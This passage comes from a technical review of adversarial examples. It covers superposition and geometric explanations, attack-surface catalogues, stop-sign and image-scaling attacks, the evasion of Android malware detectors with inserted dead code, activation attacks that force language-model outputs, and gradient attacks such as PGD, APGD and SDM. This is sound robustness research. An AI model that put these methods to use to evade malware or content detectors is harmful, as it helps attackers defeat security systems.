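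Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

They compared the formula's perturbations with those that a multi-step attack found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. This match is weak evidence for the role of feature overlap. Because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the score difference between the two classes, and a gradient attack should find something close to it whether or not features overlap.

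Removing the overlap is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned to represent the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. When the number of dimensions was fixed, adding classes lowered robust accuracy. In this setting, superposition causes the vulnerability.

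Experiments on the same task provide another explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when inputs came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when correlations across all classes forced nearly the same arrangement.

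Their evidence from image classifiers is weaker. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final scores and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack affected classes other than the source and target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 as the network's effective dimension fell from 29 to 6.

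Networks without such a bottleneck are still easy to fool. This may be because features overlap in earlier layers, where nobody knows in advance what the features are, or there may be another cause. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis had left open why adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that it makes networks discard fragile features, leaving fewer to store. Using the same kind of 100-feature network, he multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

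Elimadi's result is neat partly because of how he set up the experiment. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average length of the input, which comes to about 1 at the highest sparsity. No weak feature exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can completely swamp any of them. He also chose a range of sparsity in which adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features. The experiment shows that fragile features and superposition can be parts of the same process, but it doesn't show that this happens in a real image classifier.

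### Errors in high-dimensional space

Geometry might make adversarial examples hard to avoid whatever the network learns. Gilmer and colleagues explored this in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), using two classes of points on concentric spheres. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, both classes are equally likely, and a perfect classifier exists (*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, 2019). Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error, which depends on how many errors the classifier makes but not on what kind of classifier it is.

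The proof uses isoperimetry, the property behind Bubeck and Sellke's law. Among all error regions of a given size on a sphere, a round cap leaves the other points as far away as possible. But in d dimensions, nearly all of a sphere of radius 1 lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of any equator. With 3,072 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts only 0.042 above the equator, so a typical point is about that far from an error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only roughly doubles the distance, to 0.086. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The error rate would have to be around one in 10¹⁶ for the nearest error to be 0.15 away, which is halfway to the other class.

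This shifts the question to why the classifier makes any errors at all. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier for the spheres, so the errors are avoidable. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about r√2 apart. Linking every pair of points separated by less than a threshold slightly above √2 therefore joins the inner sphere into one connected group and leaves the points on the outer sphere isolated. A small perturbation doesn't change this. The task is still extremely difficult for standard networks, even with adversarial training.

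The argument also depends on the data being spread evenly over the sphere. Real photographs may occupy a thin, structured part of the space of possible images, in which case a small set of errors might not be close to most of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, made a related argument about the dimension of the whole input space. Robust and ordinary networks with the same input size share that dimension, so it can't explain why some are more robust than others.

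### How large is the region a network calls "cat"?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the dimension of a class's perceptual manifold, which does differ between networks. They define this manifold as the set of all images that a network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. They argue that if the manifold spreads through almost the whole space, every image will be close to it.

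To sample the region, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class probability, stopping when it passes 0.9. They summarise the samples by the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 98, 1 and 1 give about 1.04. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a class gave about 10 by this measure and about 20 by another, which uses distances between neighbouring samples.

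Salvatore and colleagues then tested two predictions on 18 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust, and their regions were further from random starting images. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, while the other samples looked like noise.

The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence about the region than it appears, because a million images of pure random noise, with no network involved, would give a participation ratio of about 3,063. In an ordinary network the search has to move only a short way before it stops, so its samples are still almost entirely noise and keep the noise's ratio. The experiment does show that nearly any noise image is close to one that the network confidently calls a cat. That is already a form of adversarial vulnerability, so the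 ratio can hardly be an independent explanation of it.

The search travels further on robust networks, so the samples have more time to lose their resemblance to the starting noise. The sampling method alone could therefore produce some of the link between a low ratio and a large distance. The probability threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem because it selects images that are unusually extreme for robust networks but unremarkable for ordinary ones. On real images, ordinary networks often give probabilities of at least 0.95, while robust networks typically give 0.6 to 0.7 even when they are right.

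The comparison with photographs also isn't like for like. A cat picture with faint noise added still looks like a cat to a person, so the set of images that people would call cats also extends in every direction. The figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, none of which was produced by searching from noise. Salvatore and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their distance measurements from natural images, but this doesn't settle how many dimensions the regions have.

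They also give a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, which is four times the length of a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255. The model explains why larger regions are closer, but not why they are close enough for an attack.

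The correlation across 18 networks is consistent with Salvatore and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes adversarial examples. The training that made these networks robust could have reduced the dimension as a side effect, and no experiment varied a region's dimension directly to see whether robustness changed.

### What would separate the explanations

Fragile features and superposition are compatible explanations, since the first concerns which patterns a network learns and the second how it stores them. Together they could produce large regions of confident answers, because a network that can reach any class by adding up many weak features will have such answers close to every image. Explaining Nakkiran's black and white squares also requires overfitting to wrong labels.

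One way to test these explanations would be to reduce the overlap between features in a real image classifier without changing which features it uses. Robust accuracy should rise sharply if superposition is the main cause, but barely change if fragile features are, because a fragile pattern is easy to alter however the network stores it. Gorton and Lewis do not yet know of a way to reduce the overlap like this.

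Testing whether attacks transfer between networks may be easier. Researchers could train two networks on the same photographs while forcing them to arrange their features differently. Attacks should still transfer if they work by altering patterns in the data, but should mostly fail to transfer if they depend on a shared arrangement. Existing results can't be used to separate these explanations, because networks trained on similar data tend to share both the patterns and the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues found that even separately trained vision transformers had similar overlaps between classes.

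The geometric explanation still needs an experiment that shrinks the regions of confident answers without adversarial training. If the dimension of those regions is a cause of the sensitivity, robust accuracy should rise as they shrink. The samples would have to move through each region for much longer before it is measured, so that the starting noise doesn't dominate the result.

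## Listing the ways an attacker can change a model's input

An attacker can exploit a network's weakness only through changes they are able to make to its input. Someone who uploads a picture can set every pixel in the file, while someone with a roll of stickers can alter part of a road sign but can't choose the weather or the camera. A model's attack surface is the full list of ways an attacker can change its input. Each entry should specify where the attacker can make changes, which changes they can make there, what they know and what they want. For a social network's photo filter, one entry might describe an attacker who can upload files with any edit that leaves the person recognisable, learns only whether each upload gets through, and wants any label but "prohibited".

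### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a standard vocabulary for such entries on behalf of NIST, the US standards agency. They group attacks by goal into attacks on integrity, availability and privacy. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers, as adversarial examples do. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system. It can also work through the input, as in an energy-latency attack, where the attacker sends queries that take the model unusually long to process. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model.

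Most of the six listed capabilities concern how a model is built, such as control over its training data or source code. The two that matter most for a finished model are control of the test data (the ability to alter inputs) and query access (the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs). An attacker can have one without the other. For example, a person who puts stickers on a road sign controls an input but doesn't see the output unless they also have a car with the same system.

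Vassilev and colleagues place "gray-box" attacks between white-box and black-box attacks. In these, the attacker might, for example, know the network's design but not its weights, or have similar training data. White-box attacks assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and researchers study them mainly to test the worst case, in which the attacker also knows about any defences. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in a survey also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add limits on the attacker's queries and computing power. These limits can matter as much as knowledge when a website bans an account after a few suspicious uploads.

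### A catalogue of techniques

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 release lists 16 tactics, which are the aims of each stage of an attack, with techniques for achieving each one. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier might start with "Physical Environment Access" or "AI Model Inference API Access", then use "Craft Adversarial Data" and finally "Verify Attack". Verification is hard to detect because the attacker can test an example once on a private copy of the model, then use it against many devices that run the same model.

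The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports about 170 in May 2026. Much of the recent work concerns language models and AI agents, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026).

Each technique also has a maturity label. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked on a realistic system, and "Realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE lists white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer from another model as "Demonstrated". Only "Manual Modification", where the attacker edits the input by hand through trial and error, is "Realized". This suggests that criminals often don't need gradients, but it doesn't prove that they never use them, because the catalogue can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

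ATLAS is a good checklist of attack routes, but it does not define how large a change an attacker may make. Anyone measuring robustness has to set that limit for each route.

### Following a road sign through a camera system

The table lists the stages through which a driver-assistance system might read a road sign.

| Stage | What an attacker can change | How to measure the change |
|---|---|---|
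| Scene | The sign's surface, nearby objects, the lighting | Share of the sign covered; distances and angles at which the change works |
| Lens | The glass, with dirt or a translucent film | Share of the lens covered; light blocked at each colour |
| Sensor | The light that reaches it, for example with a laser | Brightness, colour and duration; number of saturated pixels |
| Resizing | The full-size image, given access to the file | Full-size pixels changed, and by how much; difference in the reduced image |
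| Compression | The compressed file, given access; otherwise nothing directly | Difference that remains after decompression at a stated quality |
| Network | Any input value, given access to the software | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 or ℓ0 norm of δ |
| Confidence threshold | The sign's score, through any earlier stage | Fall in the score; share of signs missed |
| Tracking over frames | One, several or all frames | Number of frames changed; longest run without the sign |

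Changes made early in the chain have to survive everything after them. If s is the scene and g stands for all the processing before the network, the network receives g(s). An attacker who adds u to the scene therefore produces the perturbation

δ = g(s + u) − g(s).

The attacker can choose u but not δ, and no choice of u produces certain values of δ. For example, no sticker can raise one pixel by 8/255 and lower the next by the same amount at every viewing distance. Changing the network's input directly gives much finer control, but it requires breaking into the car's computer, and an attacker who has done that has simpler ways to cause a crash.

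Stickers and printed patterns are the best-studied changes to the scene. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* groups them with tools for disrupting the sensor, such as laser pointers and light bulbs. Vassilev and colleagues note that object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because a detector examines many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and the attack has to work in every box that contains the sign.

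The last two stages change what counts as an error. Suppose a detector reports only signs that score at least 0.5. If an attack lowers a stop sign's score from 0.62 to 0.48, the sign disappears from the output, even if "stop sign" is still the highest-scoring class. In that case, the attack succeeds although the margin is positive. For this reason, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes the disappearance rate, the percentage of objects that a detector misses completely after the change, among its measures of success.

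Tracking makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose the system accepts a sign if it appears in at least three frames out of five, and an attack hides it in each frame with a probability of 70%. If the frames were independent, the attack would defeat one group of five frames 84% of the time, but six groups in a row (one second of video at 30 frames per second) only 34% of the time. Real frames are not independent, since a sticker that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19, so failures come in runs. An attacker with access to the video can alter a few frames or all of them, which Vassilev and colleagues call sparse and dense attacks.

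### Attacks on image scaling

Resizing can be a weakness even if the network is perfect. Suppose a program shrinks a picture from 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to the 224 by 224 that a network needs. Each pixel in the small picture corresponds to an 8 by 8 block in the large one. The simplest scaling method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 63. An attacker who knows which pixels it copies can replace just those, 1.6% of the total, with pixels from another picture. People see a stop sign with faint specks in the large picture, while the network receives a clean picture of a speed-limit sign.

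The network then classifies the image as "speed limit", which is correct for the picture it received. Making the network more robust would not help, and a test that starts from 224 by 224 images would miss the attack. The attack also works against any other network that uses the same scaling method and input size, since it requires neither gradients nor access to the weights.

The remedy is to use every pixel when shrinking the picture. If the program averages all 64 pixels in each block, changing one from black to white moves the result by only 4 on the scale of 255. To turn the small picture into a different sign, the attacker would have to change the large one by the same amount on average, and people would notice. Bilinear scaling without smoothing averages only four of the 64 pixels, so it leaves most of the weakness in place.

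Painting a real sign won't achieve this, because the paint would have to line up with individual pixels in the sensor. The attack needs access to the image file, so it threatens services that accept uploads more than it threatens cars. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) cites scaling attacks as a case where knowing the preprocessing helps the attacker. More often, preprocessing hinders the attacker, for example when compression removes a faint perturbation.

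### Changes that norms do not describe

A norm ball, the set of all perturbations up to size ε, covers only some of the changes that don't change the correct answer. Rotating a picture of a black letter on white paper by a few degrees turns some pixels at the letter's edges from black to white. This brings the ℓ∞ distance close to its maximum of 1, although anyone can still read the letter. Adding 20/255 to the red value of every pixel tints the picture only slightly, but exceeds the usual limit of 8/255. A patch replaces a small area of the picture with any pattern, so the pixels there can change by any amount. Guo and colleagues also describe latent-space attacks, which alter a network's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels.

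Other measures of similarity solve only part of the problem. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common choice, depends only on the average squared change, so it has the same faults as the ℓ2 norm. For example, moving every value by 8/255 gives 30.1 decibels, regardless of which values go up and which go down. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and structure, which is closer to what people notice. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, but an attacker may be able to fool that network too.

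Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they have to preserve.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact likeness to a given input | No convincing case found |
| The content of a given input | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| A normal appearance | A disguise that security guards won't notice |
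| A type of content or a function | Spam that still advertises; malware that still runs |
| Nothing | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

One experiment showed how much a norm leaves out by attacking an MNIST network that was then the best defence against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. The attack could make any change to the background, meaning pixels more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits themselves were intact. An even cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and found an error after a median of six attempts.

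### Changing a file rather than its features

An image classifier receives a list of numbers that is practically the image itself. A malware detector instead receives features computed from a program, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. Let z be the program and φ(z) its list of features. The attacker needs a working program z′ whose features fool the detector, so a perturbation δ is useless if no working program has the features φ(z) + δ. There is usually no way to invert φ to get a program from a list of features.

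Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of programs the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. They require an attacker to specify four things:

- which edits are available, for example adding code but not deleting it;
- which behaviour the edits must preserve;
- what would make the result look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code, the edits must survive.

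Real edits also bring unwanted changes with them. Adding one function call may require importing a library and creating the call's parameters, each of which can alter other features. The new program's features are then

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η,

where η is the list of side effects. These follow no gradient, so they can help or hurt the attacker.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real files is possible only if some permitted change δ fools the classifier. If every permitted δ also corresponds to a valid file, one that fools the classifier is enough to make an attack possible. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but programs rarely meet it.

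They tested the idea on about 170,000 Android apps, a tenth of them malicious. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that records whether each feature is present, and assumed that the attacker knew it completely. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps, estimated the side effects of each piece, and inserted the most useful ones into malware. Each inserted piece sat behind a condition that is always false but hard for an automatic analysis to recognise as such, so the new code never ran and the malware kept working as before.

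Every altered app got past the detector, excluding those on which the editing software crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. A hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to alter more features, failed just as completely. One piece of transplanted code can change many features at once, so having to alter more of them added little work for the attacker. In this case, counting changed features, as the ℓ0 norm does, overstated the protection that the hardened detector gave. The researchers checked that each altered app still installed and started on a simulated phone, but could not test every function.

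### Counting the values an attacker controls

Another way to measure an attack surface is to count the values the attacker can set independently. For a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ∞ attack sets 150,528 values, and a patch covering 5% of the image sets about 7,500. A uniform tint has three values, one for each colour channel, and a rotation has one, the angle.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested whether this count predicts an attacker's power. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of d numbers called activations. Fort changed the activations of the first a tokens and searched for values that would make the model continue with a chosen sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence he could force at least half of the time was proportional to a:

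t_max = κa.

The attack multiplier, κ, is the number of output tokens that one input token's activations can control. It was about 24 for Pythia-70M (d = 512) and about 120 for Pythia-1.4B (d = 2,048). When Fort let the attacker set only a fraction f of the activations, or required one perturbation to work on n texts at once, the limit became κfa/n. Results for twelve combinations of these settings fell close to the same line.

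To compare models, he converted both sides to bits. Each activation takes 16 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, or about 15.6 for V = 50,304. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit is

χ = 16d / (κ log₂V).

For Pythia-70M this gives 8,192/(24.2 × 15.6), or about 22. The five Pythia models ranged from 15 to 25, although the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Counting bits also helps explain why replacing tokens is so much weaker than changing activations. On Pythia-70M, controlling one output token took about eight replaced tokens or 1/24 of a token's activations, a difference of nearly 200 times. For each bit of output controlled, however, replacing tokens took about 8 bits of input and changing activations took about 22.

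These results support the idea that the number of values matters, but χ varies between models. It was 49 for Phi-1 and 27 for Phi-1.5, which have the same number of parameters and the same d. Fort also set no perturbation budget, so the attacker could change each activation by any amount. A ball of radius 8/255 has the same number of dimensions as one of radius 1/255 but contains far more errors. And the random lines that defeated Gilmer and colleagues' MNIST network take only two or three numbers to describe. The count is most useful for comparing routes that are otherwise alike. Fort is concerned that systems that feed images or retrieved documents into a language model as activations give outsiders many more values to work with than text does. However, an attacker who supplies an image controls those activations only through the image encoder.

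### Do real attackers follow the rules?

Most research on defences assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may add any perturbation with a norm of at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in more than fifty papers, many of which cited security as their motive, but could not find a real system that forces an attacker to follow them. An attacker may prefer a change that nobody notices, but can usually use a more visible one if that fails.

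Their main example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it could design a subtle pattern, print it and hope it works in all weather. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also fall over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. Similarly, someone trying to pass a guarded checkpoint would rather have a good mask than glasses that fool only the camera.

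They also point out that an attacker may not need to perturb the input. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes this attack easier, so such a defence can increase robust accuracy and still make a system less secure.

Later evidence about real attacks mostly supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used an optimisation algorithm.

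Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, disagreed with part of it. He argued that the total number of errors matters less to security than how easy they are to find, repeat and transfer to other models. The fast gradient sign method produces a single point for each image, a tiny part of the space, yet that point fools most undefended networks. He suggested choosing a model according to how often attacks are likely. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 5 percentage points and raises it under attack by 60, it is worthwhile once more than 5/65, or 7.7%, of inputs are attacks. For one real defence the threshold was 7.1%. If accuracy under attack is overestimated, the true threshold is higher than the calculated one.

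Small norm-bounded changes should not change an image's correct label, so a computer can score millions of altered images without anyone relabelling them. Goodfellow and colleagues originally meant the norm ball as a toy problem that could be scored this way, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions mostly involve training directly on the perturbations used in the test and don't carry over, as their MNIST experiment shows.

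Croce and colleagues view the norm ball as a minimal test, necessary but not sufficient. This holds if the real attacker can make every change in the ball. Robust accuracy can only fall as the set of permitted changes grows, so a photo filter that fails at 8/255 will also fail against people who can upload any file. It doesn't hold for the stop sign or the Android apps, because stickers and transplanted code can't produce most of the perturbations in the ball. Passing or failing the standard test therefore doesn't determine whether a network can resist stickers.

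## Searching for adversarial examples with gradients

A white-box attacker can search for permitted changes that will fool the network. Given an image x and a budget ε, the attacker usually looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L(x + δ), while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1. Each step normally takes one forward pass through the model to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the input gradient.

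### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues goes straight to the edge of the budget:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one forward and one backward pass. It is exact for a linear classifier and often works on deep networks. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.1, on images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, raised a CIFAR-10 network's error rate to 87%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97%. FGSM does much worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tried it on ImageNet with random target classes and searched for any ε that worked, but it reached the target for only 2% of images. A version that takes many small steps, with a new gradient each time, succeeded on 99%.

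Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard multi-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ whenever it becomes longer than ε.

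PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker repeats the search from several such points in case one run gets stuck. R restarts of T steps take R × T forward passes and as many backward passes. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. Even if that is right, a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong answer.

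### Three steps by hand

Take a classifier with two inputs, one ReLU and the margin

m(x) = 8.8 − 10x₁ − 5x₂ + 8·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.1).

The original input is (0.5, 0.5), with a margin of 1.3. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.2, so each coordinate must stay between 0.3 and 0.7. With two classes, raising the cross-entropy loss is the same as lowering the margin. At the original input, the ReLU is off and the margin has slopes of −10 and −5, so FGSM raises both coordinates by 0.2. At (0.7, 0.7), however, the ReLU is on and the margin is 0.7, so the answer is still correct.

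PGD with a step size of 0.1, started from the original input, does better.

| Step | Slopes before the step | Point after the step | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10, −5 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| 2 | −2, +3 | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 3 | −2, +3 | (0.8, 0.4), projected to (0.7, 0.4) | −0.2 |

After the first step the ReLU switches on, and the slope for x₂ changes sign. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it now lowers x₂. FGSM raises x₂ by the full budget because it uses only the gradient at the starting point. The third PGD step takes x₁ to 0.8, outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.7. The margin is now negative, so the attack has succeeded.

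In a fourth step, PGD would raise x₂ to 0.5 again and the margin would return to 0.1, because the ReLU is exactly at its threshold at (0.7, 0.4), where software normally treats its slope as zero. With a fixed step size, the search would then alternate between these two points forever.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size for many of PGD's failures. A poor choice can ruin the attack, and the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer adds little. PGD also has no way to react when the loss stops rising. Their Auto-PGD, or APGD, adds some momentum from the previous step:

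z = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The step size α starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves α if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves α if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and α didn't change there. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so APGD explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The user chooses only the number of steps, each of which still requires one forward and one backward pass.

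Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average improvement was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest single version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD.

### Choosing the loss

Replacing the loss made a bigger difference. APGD's average fell from 54.00% with cross-entropy to 49.46% with the difference between two logits. One reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes when the model is very confident. With two classes it is

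∇L = −(1 − p)∇m,

where p is the probability of the correct class. At a margin of 5, the factor 1 − p is about 0.007. This does no harm to a signed step, which ignores the gradient's size. At a margin of 120, the factor is about 10⁻⁵², and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays where it is.

Large logits are enough to make gradients unusable, even if the decision boundary is very close. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then removes the division after training. Carlini and Wagner found that this raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the cross-entropy restored usable gradients for one of the attacks that had failed. Croce and Hein saw the same problem in a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were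 zero for almost every input value.

The simplest alternative is the negative margin, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If "cat" scores 7.1, "dog" 5.8 and "truck" 3.1, the DLR is −1.3/4.0 = −0.325, and multiplying every logit by ten leaves it unchanged.

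Average robust accuracy under APGD was 48.53% with DLR, the lowest of the three losses, but DLR can fail too. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a model that gives nearly equal scores to unusual inputs, which brings DLR's denominator close to zero. The model's robust accuracy under APGD was 20% with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy, so it is safer to try more than one loss.

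Cross-entropy has another weakness. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the model makes an error only when a wrong class has a higher probability. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the best wrong class 20%, so the attack has failed, and the loss is 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 35% and a wrong class 57%, so the attack has succeeded, but the loss is only 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first version, because its loss is higher.

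On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD failed on 190 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for which the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded. On average, PGD's failed examples had the higher loss. Liu and colleagues designed their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), to avoid this, and it failed on only 20 of the 190. SDM divides its steps into stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class, P_y. In each later stage n, until the answer is wrong, SDM maximises

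(P_w − P_y) / (P_w − P_n),

where P_w is the highest probability of any wrong class and P_n is the nth-highest probability overall. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) This pushes down one competing class after another so that the leading wrong class can rise. A run of 500 steps consists of four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

Their main comparison used a budget of 8/255 and 500 steps per attack, which APGD split into ten runs of 50. The table shows success rates on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and with MART, a variant of it. It also shows the average over these two and two other variants.

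| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | Average of four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.6% | 48.5% | 49.3% |
| APGD | 57.3% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56.3% | 53.7% | 52.5% |
| SDM | 58.8% | 54.4% | 54.3% |

SDM beat APGD by 4.2 points but the Carlini and Wagner attack by only 1.8, so much of its gain over APGD probably comes from avoiding cross-entropy rather than from the stages. On CIFAR-10, APGD was slightly ahead of SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles and stages using some of the same networks and defences used in the evaluation, but at 50 steps the best few settings differed by only about 0.02 points, so tuning hardly explains the lead. Each SDM step took 2 to 10% longer than a PGD step.

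### Looking for the smallest perturbation

PGD, APGD and SDM each test one fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest δ that causes an error, so a single run shows which budgets are enough to fool the model on that image. The distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, since a smaller perturbation may exist.

DeepFool, a 2016 method by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, treats the network as linear near the current point and calculates the shortest ℓ2 step to the decision boundary. It takes that step, computes new slopes and repeats until the answer is wrong. With two classes, each step is

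−m(x)·∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂².

In the two-input classifier above, DeepFool's first step is (0.104, 0.052). This step would reach the boundary if the ReLU stayed off, but the ReLU switches on and the margin is still 0.448. The second step, (0.069, −0.103), reaches the boundary at about (0.673, 0.449), and a slight push takes the input across. The total perturbation has length 0.180. The nearest boundary point, (0.66, 0.44), is 0.171 away, so DeepFool overestimates the distance by about 6%. For two classes, each step takes one forward and one backward pass. With more classes, DeepFool needs the gradient of each competing logit, which takes more backward passes.

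Carlini and Wagner search more thoroughly. For a target class t, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c·max(max Z(x + δ, i) − Z(x + δ, t), 0), with the inner maximum over all i ≠ t.

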